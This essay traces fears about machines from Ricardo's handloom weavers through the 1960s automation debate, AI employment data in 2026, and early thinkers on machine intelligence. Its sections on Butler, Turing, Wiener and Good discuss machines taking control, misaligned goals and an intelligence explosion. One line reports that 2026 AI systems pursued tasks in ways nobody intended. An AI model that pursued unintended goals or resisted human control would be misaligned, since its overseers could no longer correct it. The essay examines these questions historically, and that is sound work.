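Ricardo had assumed that anything that raised the income of landlords and capitalists would also raise the total output on which workers depend. He now saw that this income could hold steady or grow while total output shrank. Owners could therefore have good reason to buy machines that left workers worse off.

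Ricardo knew his example was artificial. He had imagined a sudden invention, which the capitalist paid for by taking workers away from producing food. He thought real inventions spread gradually and owners mostly pay for them out of new savings. Cheaper goods would also let capitalists save more, and the extra capital would in time create more jobs. He opposed discouraging machinery because owners would then move their capital abroad, and all the jobs it supported at home would be lost. Later economists dropped the wage fund, partly because employers can borrow or pay wages out of current sales. But they kept the idea that an invention can be profitable for its owner and still reduce the demand for labour.

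Acemoglu and Johnson think that events changed Ricardo's mind. He had rejected much the same argument in 1817, when the economist John Barton put it to him by letter. He then entered Parliament and sat on a committee on poor relief while handloom weavers were repeatedly protesting. Their discontent helped bring about a demonstration for political reform by perhaps 60,000 people in Manchester in August 1819, which troops broke up in what became known as the Peterloo Massacre. Nobody has found a statement by Ricardo that the weavers persuaded him, so the explanation is plausible but unproven.

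### The handloom weavers

Handloom weaving, which had given work to spinners who lost theirs, was hurt most by the machines that followed. According to Acemoglu and Johnson, handloom weavers' wages, adjusted for prices, fell by more than half between 1806 and 1820. Over a few decades, a smaller number of power-loom workers replaced several hundred thousand weavers. These workers earned less than the weavers once had and worked in dangerous conditions.

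Power looms can hardly explain the whole collapse in wages, since Britain had only about 14,000 of them in 1820, against roughly 240,000 handloom weavers. The wars with Napoleon had also disrupted trade, and handloom weaving was so easy to enter that it had filled up with people who had few alternatives. As factories multiplied after 1820, they removed any chance that wages would recover.

Mokyr and colleagues agree that the change was painful, and two of them have suggested elsewhere that it may have pushed some workers into crime when their skills lost their value. But they describe it as largely over within a generation, and they find that machinery did not cause mass unemployment. The weavers' children could work in the mills or train as engineers and telegraph operators, and after 1840 more families could emigrate to North America, though this was little comfort to a weaver who was already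 45 when the work disappeared.

Workers outside the declining trades did better, but slowly. The economic historian Charles Feinstein, whose estimates Mokyr and colleagues cite, found that British wages hardly rose before 1815 and that by the mid-1850s they were less than 30 per cent higher than in the 1780s, a rise of under 0.4 per cent a year. The historian Hans-Joachim Voth judged that workers got even these modest gains by working longer and harder in unhealthier workplaces. The figures are disputed, but by many estimates wages took longer than an average working lifetime to catch up with productivity.

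The two groups of economists largely agree about these facts but differ over what to emphasise. Mokyr and his co-authors stress the new products and occupations that eventually made most people better off, while Acemoglu and Johnson stress how long this took and blame much of the delay on politics. Fewer than one man in ten could vote before 1832, and workers had no legal right to bargain together, so employers could keep most of the gains. On politics, Acemoglu and Johnson follow the historian E. P. Thompson, who argued in *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963) that factories shifted power from workers to owners.

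### The fear of the factory

Many complaints about factories were about too much work. People who wove or knitted at home could decide when to start and stop, at least in principle. Mill owners imposed fixed hours and enforced them with bells, fines and locked gates. Thompson argued that workers disliked this discipline so much that they resisted factories even before the factories had powered machinery. The work was also dangerous. Parliamentary evidence published in 1837 describes accidents that took the skin off "down to the bone".

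Some critics thought that factory work damaged workers' minds, and feared that it would make them resemble machines. Adam Smith, who admired the division of labour, warned in 1776 that people who spend their lives on a few simple operations generally become about as "stupid and ignorant" as a human being can. Karl Marx argued in the 1840s that capitalism alienated workers from one another and from themselves. Many later critics have instead feared machines that resemble people.

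Some of this criticism was nostalgic. Farm and cottage work was often dirty and dangerous too, and Mokyr and colleagues mention research suggesting that people before the Industrial Revolution rested so much because they were ill and underfed. But workers did lose control over their own day, and higher wages did not restore it.

By the middle of the twentieth century, the worry had reversed. In Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Player Piano* (1952), machines do nearly all the work, and people suffer because they have nothing useful to do.

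### The American automation alarm

Norbert Wiener, who later warned about machines escaping human control, warned about job losses in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950). He called the automatic machine "the precise equivalent of slave labor", as quoted in an essay in The American Interest, and reasoned that anyone who competes with slave labour must accept its economic conditions. He predicted unemployment that would make even the depression of the 1930s "seem a pleasant joke", and he thought office workers were no safer than manual workers.

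For a while the economy seemed to prove him right. American unemployment was about 3 per cent at the end of the Korean War in 1953, but after each later recession the economy recovered with a higher unemployment rate than before.

Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, forecast that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do. The American Interest dates the forecast to 1956, but historians of AI usually take it from Simon's 1965 book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*, so 1965 is the safer date. By 1985, machines were still nowhere near doing all human work. Even so, Simon did not expect mass unemployment, because he thought people would keep the jobs in which machines had the smallest advantage over them.

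The most famous statement of the alarm came from the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), a group of 35 mostly left-wing intellectuals, activists and technologists who wrote an open letter to President Lyndon Johnson. They saw revolutions under way in weaponry, human rights and cybernation, the combination of computers with self-regulating machines. Cybernation concerned them most. They believed it would allow almost unlimited production with less and less human labour.

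The committee's main evidence was that output per hour of work had grown by more than 3.5 per cent a year from 1961 to 1963, faster than the postwar average, while unemployment had stayed at or above 5.5 per cent since the start of the decade. It concluded that machines were improving faster than many people could keep up. It also thought that the official figures missed much of the problem because they left out people who had given up looking for work. Including them, it estimated that more than eight million people wanted jobs, twice the official number. Unemployment was about 15 per cent among teenagers and 30 per cent among Black teenagers. The committee warned that Black Americans were demanding a fair share of jobs just as the jobs were disappearing.

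The committee thought that most people could buy things only if they had a job, and that there would soon be too few jobs. It did not want to slow the machines down, and instead proposed that the government guarantee every person and family an adequate income "as a matter of right". It also asked what "man's role" would be once his material needs no longer depended on his own activities. It hoped that many people would turn to teaching, learning and other work with people, but admitted it could not predict how people would live in the long run.

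The sociologist David Riesman proposed a federal Office of Recreation to help Americans cope with their coming free time. Francis B. Sayre, the dean of Washington Cathedral, said that automation worried him more than nuclear war. He was concerned less about lost wages than about the purpose of society. If scientists built machines to run society, he said, they would need theologians to tell them what kind of society people wanted, and he was not sure that religious institutions could do that. For Sayre and Riesman, the threat to jobs had become partly an ontological one, because people had long seen work as a large part of the purpose of human life.

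### The Commission's answer

Congress set up the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress in 1964 to study the problem. Its fourteen members included the economist Robert Solow, the sociologist Daniel Bell and Walter Reuther, president of the car workers' union. Thomas Watson Jr. of IBM also took part, but he dissociated himself from any recommendation about computers because his company sold them. The commission published its conclusions in *Technology and the American Economy* (1966).

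The Commission first asked whether productivity was growing dramatically faster than before. In the private economy, output per hour grew by about 2 per cent a year between 1909 and 1947, and by 3.2 per cent a year from 1947 to 1965. Much of this acceleration came from farming, and outside agriculture the growth rate rose only from 2 to 2.5 per cent. The Commission considered the acceleration substantial, since output per hour doubles in about 24 years at 3 per cent a year. But it saw no sharp break with the past and did not expect one in the next decade.

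The members then explained unemployment with arithmetic. If workers produce 3 per cent more per hour each year, the labour force grows by 1 per cent and average hours do not change, output must grow by about 4 per cent to keep unemployment steady. Between 1953 and 1960, American output grew by only 2.4 per cent a year, less than half its earlier rate, while the labour force was growing faster than before. Another 0.4 percentage points of growth a year would have stopped unemployment from rising.

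The Commission therefore blamed weak demand. The country could produce more each year, but households, businesses and the government were not buying enough to keep everyone at work. The best evidence came from the 1960s, when the government cut taxes and spent more. Output grew by over 4.5 per cent a year, and unemployment fell from 5.6 per cent at the end of 1960 to 4.1 per cent at the end of 1965, even though productivity kept rising. If machines had been the main cause of unemployment, a tax cut should not have helped so much.

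The Commission acknowledged that machines put particular people out of work. It concluded that technology eliminates "jobs, not work". In his introduction, chairman Howard Bowen noted that coal mining employment had fallen by 46 per cent in seven years. He also described how farm machinery had driven many Black workers to the cities just as semi-skilled factory jobs were disappearing there.

The National Commission's proposals were more radical than its calm diagnosis might suggest. It wanted the government to be an employer of last resort, offering useful public work to people whom nobody else would hire. It also called for a minimum family income, a position close to the Triple Revolution committee's, though reached by different reasoning. It further proposed fourteen years of free education, a national computer system for matching people with jobs, and help for families who needed to leave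 declining areas. Five members, including Reuther, complained that the report lacked urgency, while two industrialists thought it gave technology too little credit. The commission looked only ten years ahead, and its report left open what might happen after that.

### Why the alarm faded, and what came later

By the time the Commission reported, officials were starting to worry about inflation and a shortage of workers. Spending on the Vietnam War helped bring unemployment down to 3.4 per cent. Machines had also spread more slowly than the anecdotes suggested. According to The American Interest, a survey of the country's 36 largest industries found 16 in which automation was unlikely over the next decade. General Motors had begun using an industrial robot, the Unimate, to move red-hot door handles at a factory in 1961, but labour was plentiful and few manufacturers wanted a costly, unproven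 machine. Public attention moved to the war and civil rights, and later to pollution. The Triple Revolution committee had expected productivity to grow even faster, but productivity growth slowed sharply after 1973.

The American Interest argues that the worst mistake came after the debate about automation had ended. Hardly anyone was discussing it when it began to do serious damage to American industrial jobs, after the recession of 1973–74. Mass unemployment did not follow, but the economist David Autor describes the result as polarisation. Wage gains went mainly to workers at the top and bottom of the pay scale, while those in the middle, who did more of the routine work that machines could take over, lost ground. The MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative holds that waves of automation since 1980 have reduced the real wages of the workers they affected.

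Politicians often blamed Japan, and later China, rather than machines. Imports did put many factory workers out of work, so it is hard to say exactly how much of the damage machines caused. Still, Wiener was wrong about general unemployment and partly right about who was at risk, since many of the people who lost out worked in offices.

### Why work did not run out

In both episodes machines took over tasks that had employed many people, yet most people continued to work. One reason is that machines also create work. Mokyr and colleagues point out that factories needed mechanics to repair equipment, supervisors to oversee workers, and accountants to keep track of businesses larger than any before. Cheaper goods also sell in greater quantities, which raises demand for the parts of the job that machines cannot yet do, as when mechanical spinning created so much work for weavers. And customers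 who spend less on cloth have more to spend on other things, which other people must make.

Inventors also created new products, and with them new occupations. There were no telegraph operators when Ricardo wrote, and the economists of his time largely failed to foresee such jobs.

Acemoglu and Johnson explain the importance of these new tasks through the worker's marginal product, which is the amount that one more worker would add to a firm's income. A firm hires another worker if that amount is greater than the cost of employing them. Automation can lower marginal product even while it raises average output per worker. If a mill installs power looms and dismisses nine of its ten weavers, for example, it produces far more cloth per employee but has no use for another weaver. New tasks raise marginal product because they give an additional worker something valuable to do. Acemoglu and Johnson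 think that such tasks did not become widespread until after about 1850, which would help to explain why British wages lagged behind productivity for so long.

People also took some of the gains as free time. In the rich Western economies, the average worker put in about 2,950 hours in 1870 and 1,500 in 1998. Machines did make much human labour unnecessary, but most of the reduction came as shorter days and longer holidays, which people generally welcomed. In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes expected hours to keep falling until a fifteen-hour week was enough. They have not fallen nearly that far, and Mokyr and his co-authors add that free time is unevenly spread. In the United States, the least educated people have gained the most leisure since the 1960s, in some cases because they could not find work.

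### Workers and horses

All of these mechanisms depend on people being able to do something better or more cheaply than machines. Horses no longer could once engines improved, so economists have often used them as a warning.

Ricardo imagined a farmer who employs a hundred men and finds that the food of fifty of them could support horses that would produce more. The farmer replaces the fifty men with horses, and the men become redundant unless the farm's income rises enough to employ them as well. A century later, tractors replaced the horses. In the early 1980s the economist Wassily Leontief suggested that the role of human beings in production might shrink as the role of horses had.

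Demand for horses grew for decades after steam arrived, because railways carried people and freight between towns and horses hauled them to and from the stations. Then cars, lorries and tractors took over the short journeys and the ploughing. The United States had more than twenty million horses and mules in the early twentieth century and about three million by 1960. Horses had been used essentially for their muscle power, which engines could now provide for less than the cost of keeping a horse, and no new industry needed them in comparable numbers.

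People can do far more than horses can. As machines took over heavy lifting and repetitive handwork, people moved into work that required calculation, language or judgement. Whether the comparison with horses holds therefore depends on whether machines can also do the new tasks, and at what price. In an 1821 letter that Acemoglu and Johnson quote, Ricardo wrote that if machines could do all the work that people do, "there would be no demand for labor".

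Some economists think this conclusion is hasty, for the reason Simon gave. Even if machines are better at everything, there may not be enough of them to do everything, so it makes sense to use them where their advantage is greatest and leave the rest to people. This principle, called comparative advantage, shows that people could still find work, but not that the work would pay enough to live on. If owners can add machines cheaply, competition could push wages for the remaining jobs below the cost of food and rent, much as it pushed the value of a horse's work below the cost of its feed.

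Even then, people would differ from horses in two ways. Customers may want a human for some services, such as caring for a child or conducting a funeral. People can also own machines and vote for a share of what the machines produce. However, ownership and votes protect incomes more than jobs, and most handloom weavers had neither.

In 2015, Mokyr and colleagues called it "frighteningly plausible" that this time would be different. The machines of the Industrial Revolution could not reason, read or make quick decisions, but future ones might. Mokyr and colleagues also noted that people had made such predictions many times before.

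### AI and jobs since 2022

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that within one to five years AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise American unemployment to 10–20 per cent. This has not happened so far. *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)* (Berger, 2026) puts unemployment in November 2026 at 4.03 per cent, the lowest since January 2025, although payrolls fell by 6,000. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that employers laid off only about 1 per cent of their workers in September and that new claims for unemployment benefit were at a record low in early November.

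The strongest sign that AI is affecting employment is among young workers. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used American payroll data to compare occupations in which AI can do much of the work with those in which it can do little (Smith 2026, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*). They found no general loss of jobs. But by June 2026, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was about 19 per cent lower than it would have been had it kept pace with employment among their peers in less exposed occupations. The gap had been 15 per cent a year earlier, and there was no such gap among experienced workers.

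Firms seem to have hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more of them, and the declines in young people's employment were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to assist with them. Employment fell for young workers mainly in jobs that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, while it grew for experienced workers in jobs that rely on knowledge gained through practice. This is roughly what one would expect if AI had learned mostly from text. Hiring fewer young people also raises a problem for the future, because people acquire practical knowledge in junior jobs.

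The three economists do not claim to have proved that AI is the cause. The gap remains when they exclude technology companies or allow for higher interest rates, which counts against two of the main alternative explanations. But it shrinks when they allow for education, and it is larger in their payroll data than in national surveys. Some of the trends also began before AI was widely used. Because the gap is relative, some of it could reflect growth in the less exposed occupations.

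Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for an effect of AI on recent graduates' unemployment in a national household survey and did not find one. They examined June, July and August 2026, because graduates' unemployment is highest when a new class enters the job market. The rate did not jump compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to the rates for older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but this broader rate still did not rise significantly in 2026.

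*Class of 2026*, from the Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank, reports that unemployment has risen over three years for young people with and without degrees, even though graduates are much more likely to work in occupations exposed to AI. If AI were the main cause, unemployment should have risen more among graduates.

These findings may be compatible. A graduate who fails to find work as a programmer and becomes a teacher lowers employment among young programmers but is not unemployed. The Stanford economists' method would detect that change, but Fairlie and Wu's would not. A household survey also includes relatively few recent graduates, so it could miss a moderate effect.

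Evidence from France fits this reading. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found in *Generative AI* that since late 2022, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in the occupations where AI can most easily do or assist with the work. Fewer contracts are ending as well, and firms that use AI intensively do not differ significantly from other firms in total employment.

Researchers who study the whole labour market have mostly found little effect from AI. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* compared the mix of occupations before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 with the mix 33 months later and found it broadly stable. In October 2026, the Budget Lab at Yale, which took part in that work, still found no clear link between AI and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

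*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports a more worrying figure from two American research groups, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US. They estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if the growth of 2005–19 had continued. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The fall is striking, but the estimate of 1.5 million depends on the assumption that the earlier growth would have continued. The researchers say that higher interest rates and excessive hiring during the pandemic may explain part of the gap.

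Goldman Sachs economists expect AI to displace more workers after 2027, especially in the next recession. Lichtenberg describes the pattern behind this forecast, in which the share of Americans in routine jobs fell during the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020 and did not recover. If AI follows the same pattern, low layoffs in a growing economy are weak evidence that workers are safe. The five-year period Amodei gave does not end until 2030.

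## How did people react when computers took on mental work?

In the late 1940s newspapers called the first electronic computers "electronic brains". The machines did long calculations that people had done with pencils and desk calculators, and some people who worked on them expected them to do far more. People then argued less about wages than about whether a machine could think and, before long, whether anyone could control a thinking machine.

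### Jefferson's sonnet

Geoffrey Jefferson, a Manchester neurosurgeon, made the best-known case against the idea of an electronic brain in his 1949 lecture *The mind of mechanical man*. Engineers in the same city had run one of the first stored-program computers a year earlier. Jefferson would not agree that a machine equalled a brain until it could write a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt" and know that it had written it. He thought a machine could easily be made to signal pleasure or grief, but believed that no mechanism could feel them.

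Alan Turing, who worked on the Manchester computer, told The Times that he didn't see why a machine shouldn't eventually compete with the human intellect in any field. He added that comparing sonnets by machines with sonnets by people was a little unfair, because another machine would better appreciate a sonnet written by a machine.

Turing replied more fully in his 1950 article, arguing that Jefferson's standard, taken strictly, conflicts with the polite convention that everyone thinks, since nobody can feel another person's thoughts either. He noted that examiners already question students aloud to find out whether they understand something or have learnt it parrot-fashion. He imagined an examiner asking a machine why its sonnet compared someone to a summer's day and not a winter's day. The machine answers that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. When the examiner points out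 that Christmas is a winter's day, the machine replies that the phrase means a typical one. Turing doubted that Jefferson would call such answers an easy trick.

Chatbots can now write a sonnet and defend its wording in much this way, so Turing was right about what machines would be able to do. Whether they feel anything is still an open question. Turing admitted that consciousness was mysterious, but thought he could answer his own question without solving that mystery. A chatbot's statements about its feelings are weak evidence, since its developers trained it on a great deal of human writing about feelings.

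The two men argued again on BBC radio in January 1952. The programme, published as *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (Turing and Braithwaite, 1952), is the earliest known recorded discussion of artificial intelligence.

### Can a machine originate anything?

Ada Lovelace wrote in 1843 that Babbage's Analytical Engine "has no pretensions to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Turing agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that she was describing the machines she knew, which left open what other machines might do. He also asked how anyone could be certain that their original work had not simply grown from what their teachers taught them.

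Turing wrote that machines often surprised him, usually because he had been careless in working out what they would do. He expected critics to say that the surprise was therefore his own doing, but he thought they were assuming that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. That assumption is false, since people can know all the rules of chess and nobody yet knows whether White can always force a win.

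Turing's best answer came at the end of the article, where he proposed building a simple machine and teaching it as one teaches a child. The teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". Most AI systems today are trained in roughly this way, and their developers know surprisingly little about how the systems reach their answers. Turing had no such system to show in 1950. He had taught one small machine a few things, but he considered his method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

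### Heads in the sand

Turing called another objection "Heads in the Sand". It holds that the consequences of machines thinking would be too dreadful, so we should hope and believe that they cannot. He wrote that people seldom say this so openly, but that it affects most who think about the subject. He linked both this objection and the theological one to the wish to feel superior. That wish is easiest to satisfy if humans are *necessarily* superior, because then they cannot lose their position. He expected the feeling to be strongest among intellectuals, who value thinking most. He didn't think the argument needed refuting and suggested consolation instead.

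Turing offered no evidence about how common this feeling was. But if he was right that it exists, it can lead people to deny what machines can do. A professor who would hate to be outclassed has a motive to believe that it will never happen. This complicates a familiar explanation of fear of AI, in which people exaggerate what machines can do because the machines threaten their pride. If we know only that someone's pride is at stake, we cannot tell whether they are overestimating or underestimating the machine.

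### Warnings about control, 1863–1951

Samuel Butler had raised the possibility of machines ruling people nearly a century earlier, in "Darwin among the Machines", an 1863 letter to a New Zealand newspaper. He described machines as a new kind of life that was evolving much faster than plants and animals had. He thought people were, in effect, breeding machines by keeping the designs that worked best, and were depending on them more each year. He concluded that humans would eventually be to machines what horses and dogs are to humans, probably well fed and kindly treated. He half-seriously proposed destroying every machine immediately.

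Butler was right that machines would improve quickly and that people would find it hard to live without them. His conclusion that machines would rule people doesn't follow. People also depend on wheat and have bred it for thousands of years, but wheat does not govern them. To rule, machines would need some ability to make decisions, and the steam engines of 1863 had none.

Turing supplied that missing step in two radio talks. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), given on a BBC discussion programme in Manchester, he supposed that thinking machines were possible and asked what would follow. He expected them to overtake people fairly soon after they began to think. He said they would not die and could talk to one another to sharpen their wits. *Irony with a Point* quotes his prediction that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control", as in *Erewhon*.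 He also predicted that intellectuals would oppose the machines for fear of losing their jobs.

In the other talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?* (1951), Turing said that even if people kept the machines obedient, perhaps by turning off the power at strategic moments, they would feel greatly humbled as a species. According to *Mocking AI Panic*, he thought the prospect was remote but "not astronomically remote", and would probably come within a thousand years if it came at all.

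Two of his premises have held up well. Developers can copy a trained system exactly, so what it has learnt can outlast any one machine, and some programs have become very strong at games by playing against themselves. His argument that greater intelligence leads to control is weaker. Clever people often work for less clever ones, and a machine would need some way of acting in the world and some reason to resist correction before its intelligence gave it power.

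### Wiener and Samuel

Norbert Wiener argued that people could lose control of machines even if the machines never rebelled. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he began by rejecting the popular view that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. His main example was a program that played checkers (draughts). A simple version scored possible moves using fixed weights for factors such as pieces captured and freedom to move, and chose the move with the highest score. The learning version periodically changed its weights to those that best matched the games it had won. After 10 to 20 hours, it could beat the person who had programmed it.

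Wiener argued that this kind of cleverness could be dangerous because a fast machine may finish its task before people understand what it is doing, even if they could probably understand it given enough time. Being able to stop a machine is of little use to people who don't know that they should. He compared them to patients with ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because they have lost the sensation of where their limbs are.

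The last part of Wiener's argument concerned the goals people give machines. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output might make so many unsaleable bottles that its owner went bankrupt before learning he should have stopped production six months earlier. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. Wiener concluded that if people cannot intervene once a machine has started, they must be sure that its purpose is the one they "really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". AI researchers now call this the problem of alignment, or making a system's goals and behaviour match what its makers or users intend.

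Wiener also thought that people want machines to be both intelligent and completely obedient, as they had wanted slaves to be, and that these two demands contradict each other.

Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who wrote the checkers program, published a refutation in the same journal, *Science*, four months later. "A machine is not a genie", he wrote in a passage reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that a machine has no will and that nothing comes out of it that people have not put in. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" that it derives from them by the programmer's rules. Samuel thought that anyone who disagreed had to believe either in magic or, as La Mettrie did, that human actions are as mechanical as a machine's.

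The press reported both fears and reassurances. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces a 1960 headline that began "IBM Experts Say Electronic Brains Offer No Threat". IBM sold computers, so it had a commercial reason to reassure customers. Some critics now accuse AI companies of doing the opposite and spreading alarm to make their products seem powerful. Journalists often presented the worry as an old one. *Will the computer outwit man?*, a Fortune article by Burck (1964), opened with the sorcerer's apprentice and Frankenstein's monster.

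In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Samuel (1981) had not changed his mind when he wrote notes on an early paper of Wiener's, describing Wiener's later fears as "almost paranoid" and largely unjustified. He complained that people who shared them were blaming computers for human failings. But he admitted that Wiener would have been much more worried if Wiener had foreseen how powerful computers would become.

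Samuel was right that the computers most people encountered in his lifetime, which processed payrolls, had no will. But Wiener's argument doesn't depend on machines having a will. The bottle factory in his example does exactly what its owner told it to do. The problem is that a programmer may not have foreseen the steps a machine takes towards its goal, which Samuel called "subsidiary intentions".

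Later events support Wiener on speed and on learning. In August 2012, faulty trading software lost the American firm Knight Capital more than $400 million in about 45 minutes, while its staff tried to find out what was wrong. Learning programs have since become far better than their makers at many games. In 2026, several AI companies reported systems that pursued their tasks in ways nobody had intended. No machine has yet caused the national catastrophe that Wiener feared. Freethink lists his warnings among the prophecies that didn't come true, though he wrote mostly about machines more capable than any that existed in his lifetime.

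### Good's intelligence explosion

I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken German codes with Turing during the war, published the most influential of these warnings in 1965. He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better machine than people could, and that machine could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

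Turing had used a similar image in 1950, when he compared most minds to an atomic pile below critical size. A neutron entering such a pile causes a disturbance that dies away. In a few minds, one idea sets off many more, as a neutron does in a larger pile, and Turing asked whether anyone could build a machine that did the same.

Good's first step is true by definition, since he defined the machine as better than people at everything intellectual. The explosion also requires each improvement to make the next one easy enough to keep the process going. Improvements might instead become harder to find, or depend on slow experiments and scarce computer chips. Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century, but nobody did. AI systems have since become good at programming and mathematics, both useful for building better AI, so his argument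 is more relevant now than it was in 2000. It is still uncertain whether each gain would lead to the next as he expected.

### ELIZA and Weizenbaum

ELIZA, a very simple program that Joseph Weizenbaum of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described in 1966, showed that people may credit a computer with far too much understanding. In its best-known form, it imitated a psychotherapist who mostly turns the patient's remarks back into questions. The program looked for keywords in what the person typed, chose the highest-ranked one, and applied a rule that fitted part of the sentence into a ready-made reply, changing "my" to "your". If someone mentioned their mother, it might ask about their family. If it found no keyword, it used a stock phrase, such as a request to go on. Weizenbaum chose a therapist because a therapist can ask such questions without seeming ignorant.

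Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on ELIZA, a conversation program, for months and knew what it was, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it privately. Some psychiatrists hoped similar programs could treat patients. This disturbed Weizenbaum, who thought therapy required one person to understand another's experience.

In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Joseph Weizenbaum argued that the important question was what computers *ought* to do. He distinguished deciding, which a machine can do by calculation, from choosing, which takes judgement and responsibility. He thought computers should not do work that demands wisdom or compassion, such as a judge's or a psychiatrist's, even if they could produce acceptable results. He also feared that people who thought of the mind as a computer would come to see one another as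 machines.

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", attacked Weizenbaum's book as unreasonable. He thought that moralising so vehement and vague invited authoritarian abuse by people who wanted to stop research. Weizenbaum's line is hard to draw. A patient with no access to a therapist, for example, might prefer a program to nothing. But his objection doesn't depend on machines being stupid, so it still applies to chatbots that are much better at conversation than ELIZA.

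### Computerphobia

In the 1980s computers reached ordinary offices, schools and homes, and psychologists began to write about "computerphobia". In 1981 Timothy Jay used the term to cover a reluctance to talk or think about computers, anxiety about them, and hostile thoughts towards them. People worried that they would press the wrong key and destroy something, that younger colleagues would see how little they knew, or that the machine would make their skills worthless.

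Few of these people were afraid that computers would take control, and much of the treatment consisted of patient teaching. Calling their fear a phobia made it sound like an illness, even though a typist who expected a word processor to change her job was right. The label gradually fell out of use as personal computers became easier to use and more familiar. Bolter (1984), in *Artificial Intelligence*, thought that society grew less sceptical about computers' limitations as it came to depend on them. Familiarity can relieve a fear of looking foolish, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a machine that does not yet exist would be dangerous.

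### Deep Blue and AlphaGo

Wiener reported in 1960 that some of his friends expected machines to play master-level chess within 10 to 25 years. A computer called Belle earned the title of master in the United States in 1983, within that range. World champion Garry Kasparov beat IBM's Deep Blue in 1996 but lost the rematch in New York in May 1997 by 3½ games to 2½. Deep Blue examined around 200 million positions a second. One of its moves in the second game seemed so human to Kasparov that he suspected a person had helped it, which IBM denied.

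Many players thought it would take decades for computers to beat the best humans at Go, because the game has far too many possible positions for this kind of search. Then in March 2016 AlphaGo, a system built by Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one. It had learnt from records of human games and from playing against itself. Its 37th move in the second game astonished commentators, some of whom thought it was a mistake. AlphaGo had calculated a probability of about one in 10,000 that a human player would choose that move. The move turned out to be excellent, which makes it hard to argue that a machine can produce only what people have put into it.

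People still play both games. A free phone app can now beat any chess champion, but online chess became more popular than ever, especially during the pandemic. Professionals use computers to prepare openings and check their analysis, and spectators follow a computer's evaluation as they watch. The same programs have made cheating much easier, and suspicions of cheating have soured some tournaments.

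Professional Go players seem to have become better. In a 2023 study of 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, Minkyu Shin and colleagues found that players made better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. Players also tried more new moves, and the gains did not come only from copying the programs. The loss mattered more to Lee, who retired in 2019 and explained that even if he became the best player there would be "an entity that cannot be defeated".

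These games are an encouraging precedent only up to a point. People enjoy watching other people compete, just as they still watch weightlifting even though forklifts can lift more, but a company that needs a contract translated has no similar interest in whether a person does the work.

### Redefining intelligence

After Deep Blue's victory, many people decided that chess was not a test of intelligence. According to American Heritage, people took one such victory to show only that the game could be reduced to a mass of complex calculations. Larry Tesler, an American computer scientist, had summed up this habit around 1970 by defining intelligence as whatever machines haven't done yet.

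Turing had noticed the same tendency before machines could do much. If he described a method by which a machine might do something supposedly beyond it, people weren't impressed, because any method was bound to be mechanical and they considered that "rather base". He compared looking for the real mind to peeling an onion. When people can explain an operation mechanically, they decide it is only a skin, strip it off and look underneath. They may eventually reach the real mind, or they may reach a skin with nothing in it, in which case the whole mind is mechanical.

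The habit has a reasonable defence. People generally have to plan, concentrate and learn from experience to play chess well, so skill at chess is decent evidence of a person's wider abilities. Deep Blue played better than any person but could do nothing else. It was sensible to conclude from its victory that a task may require less than people had thought. Even programs that play at a superhuman level can have odd weaknesses. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, an amateur Go player, won 14 of 15 games against a leading Go program with a simple encircling strategy that another computer had discovered. Most human players would have noticed it.

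How people judge progress toward intelligent computers can also depend on the standard they started with. An essay in The New York Review of Books on Japan's plans for such computers said that not much remained to be done by the standards Herbert Simon and his colleague Allen Newell seemed to have held 25 years earlier, but that the prospects were very dim if words like "judgment" and "understanding" kept their usual meanings.

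What people said before the machine succeeded can help distinguish honest revision from denial. If they specified what would impress them and why, and then found that the machine had taken a shortcut, they have learnt something about the task. If they name a harder task each time without explaining what was wrong with the last one, Turing's diagnosis begins to look right. Another test is to apply the new standard to people. Anyone who says that a computer needs no intelligence to find a proof should be prepared to say the same of mathematicians.

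### Mathematicians in 2026

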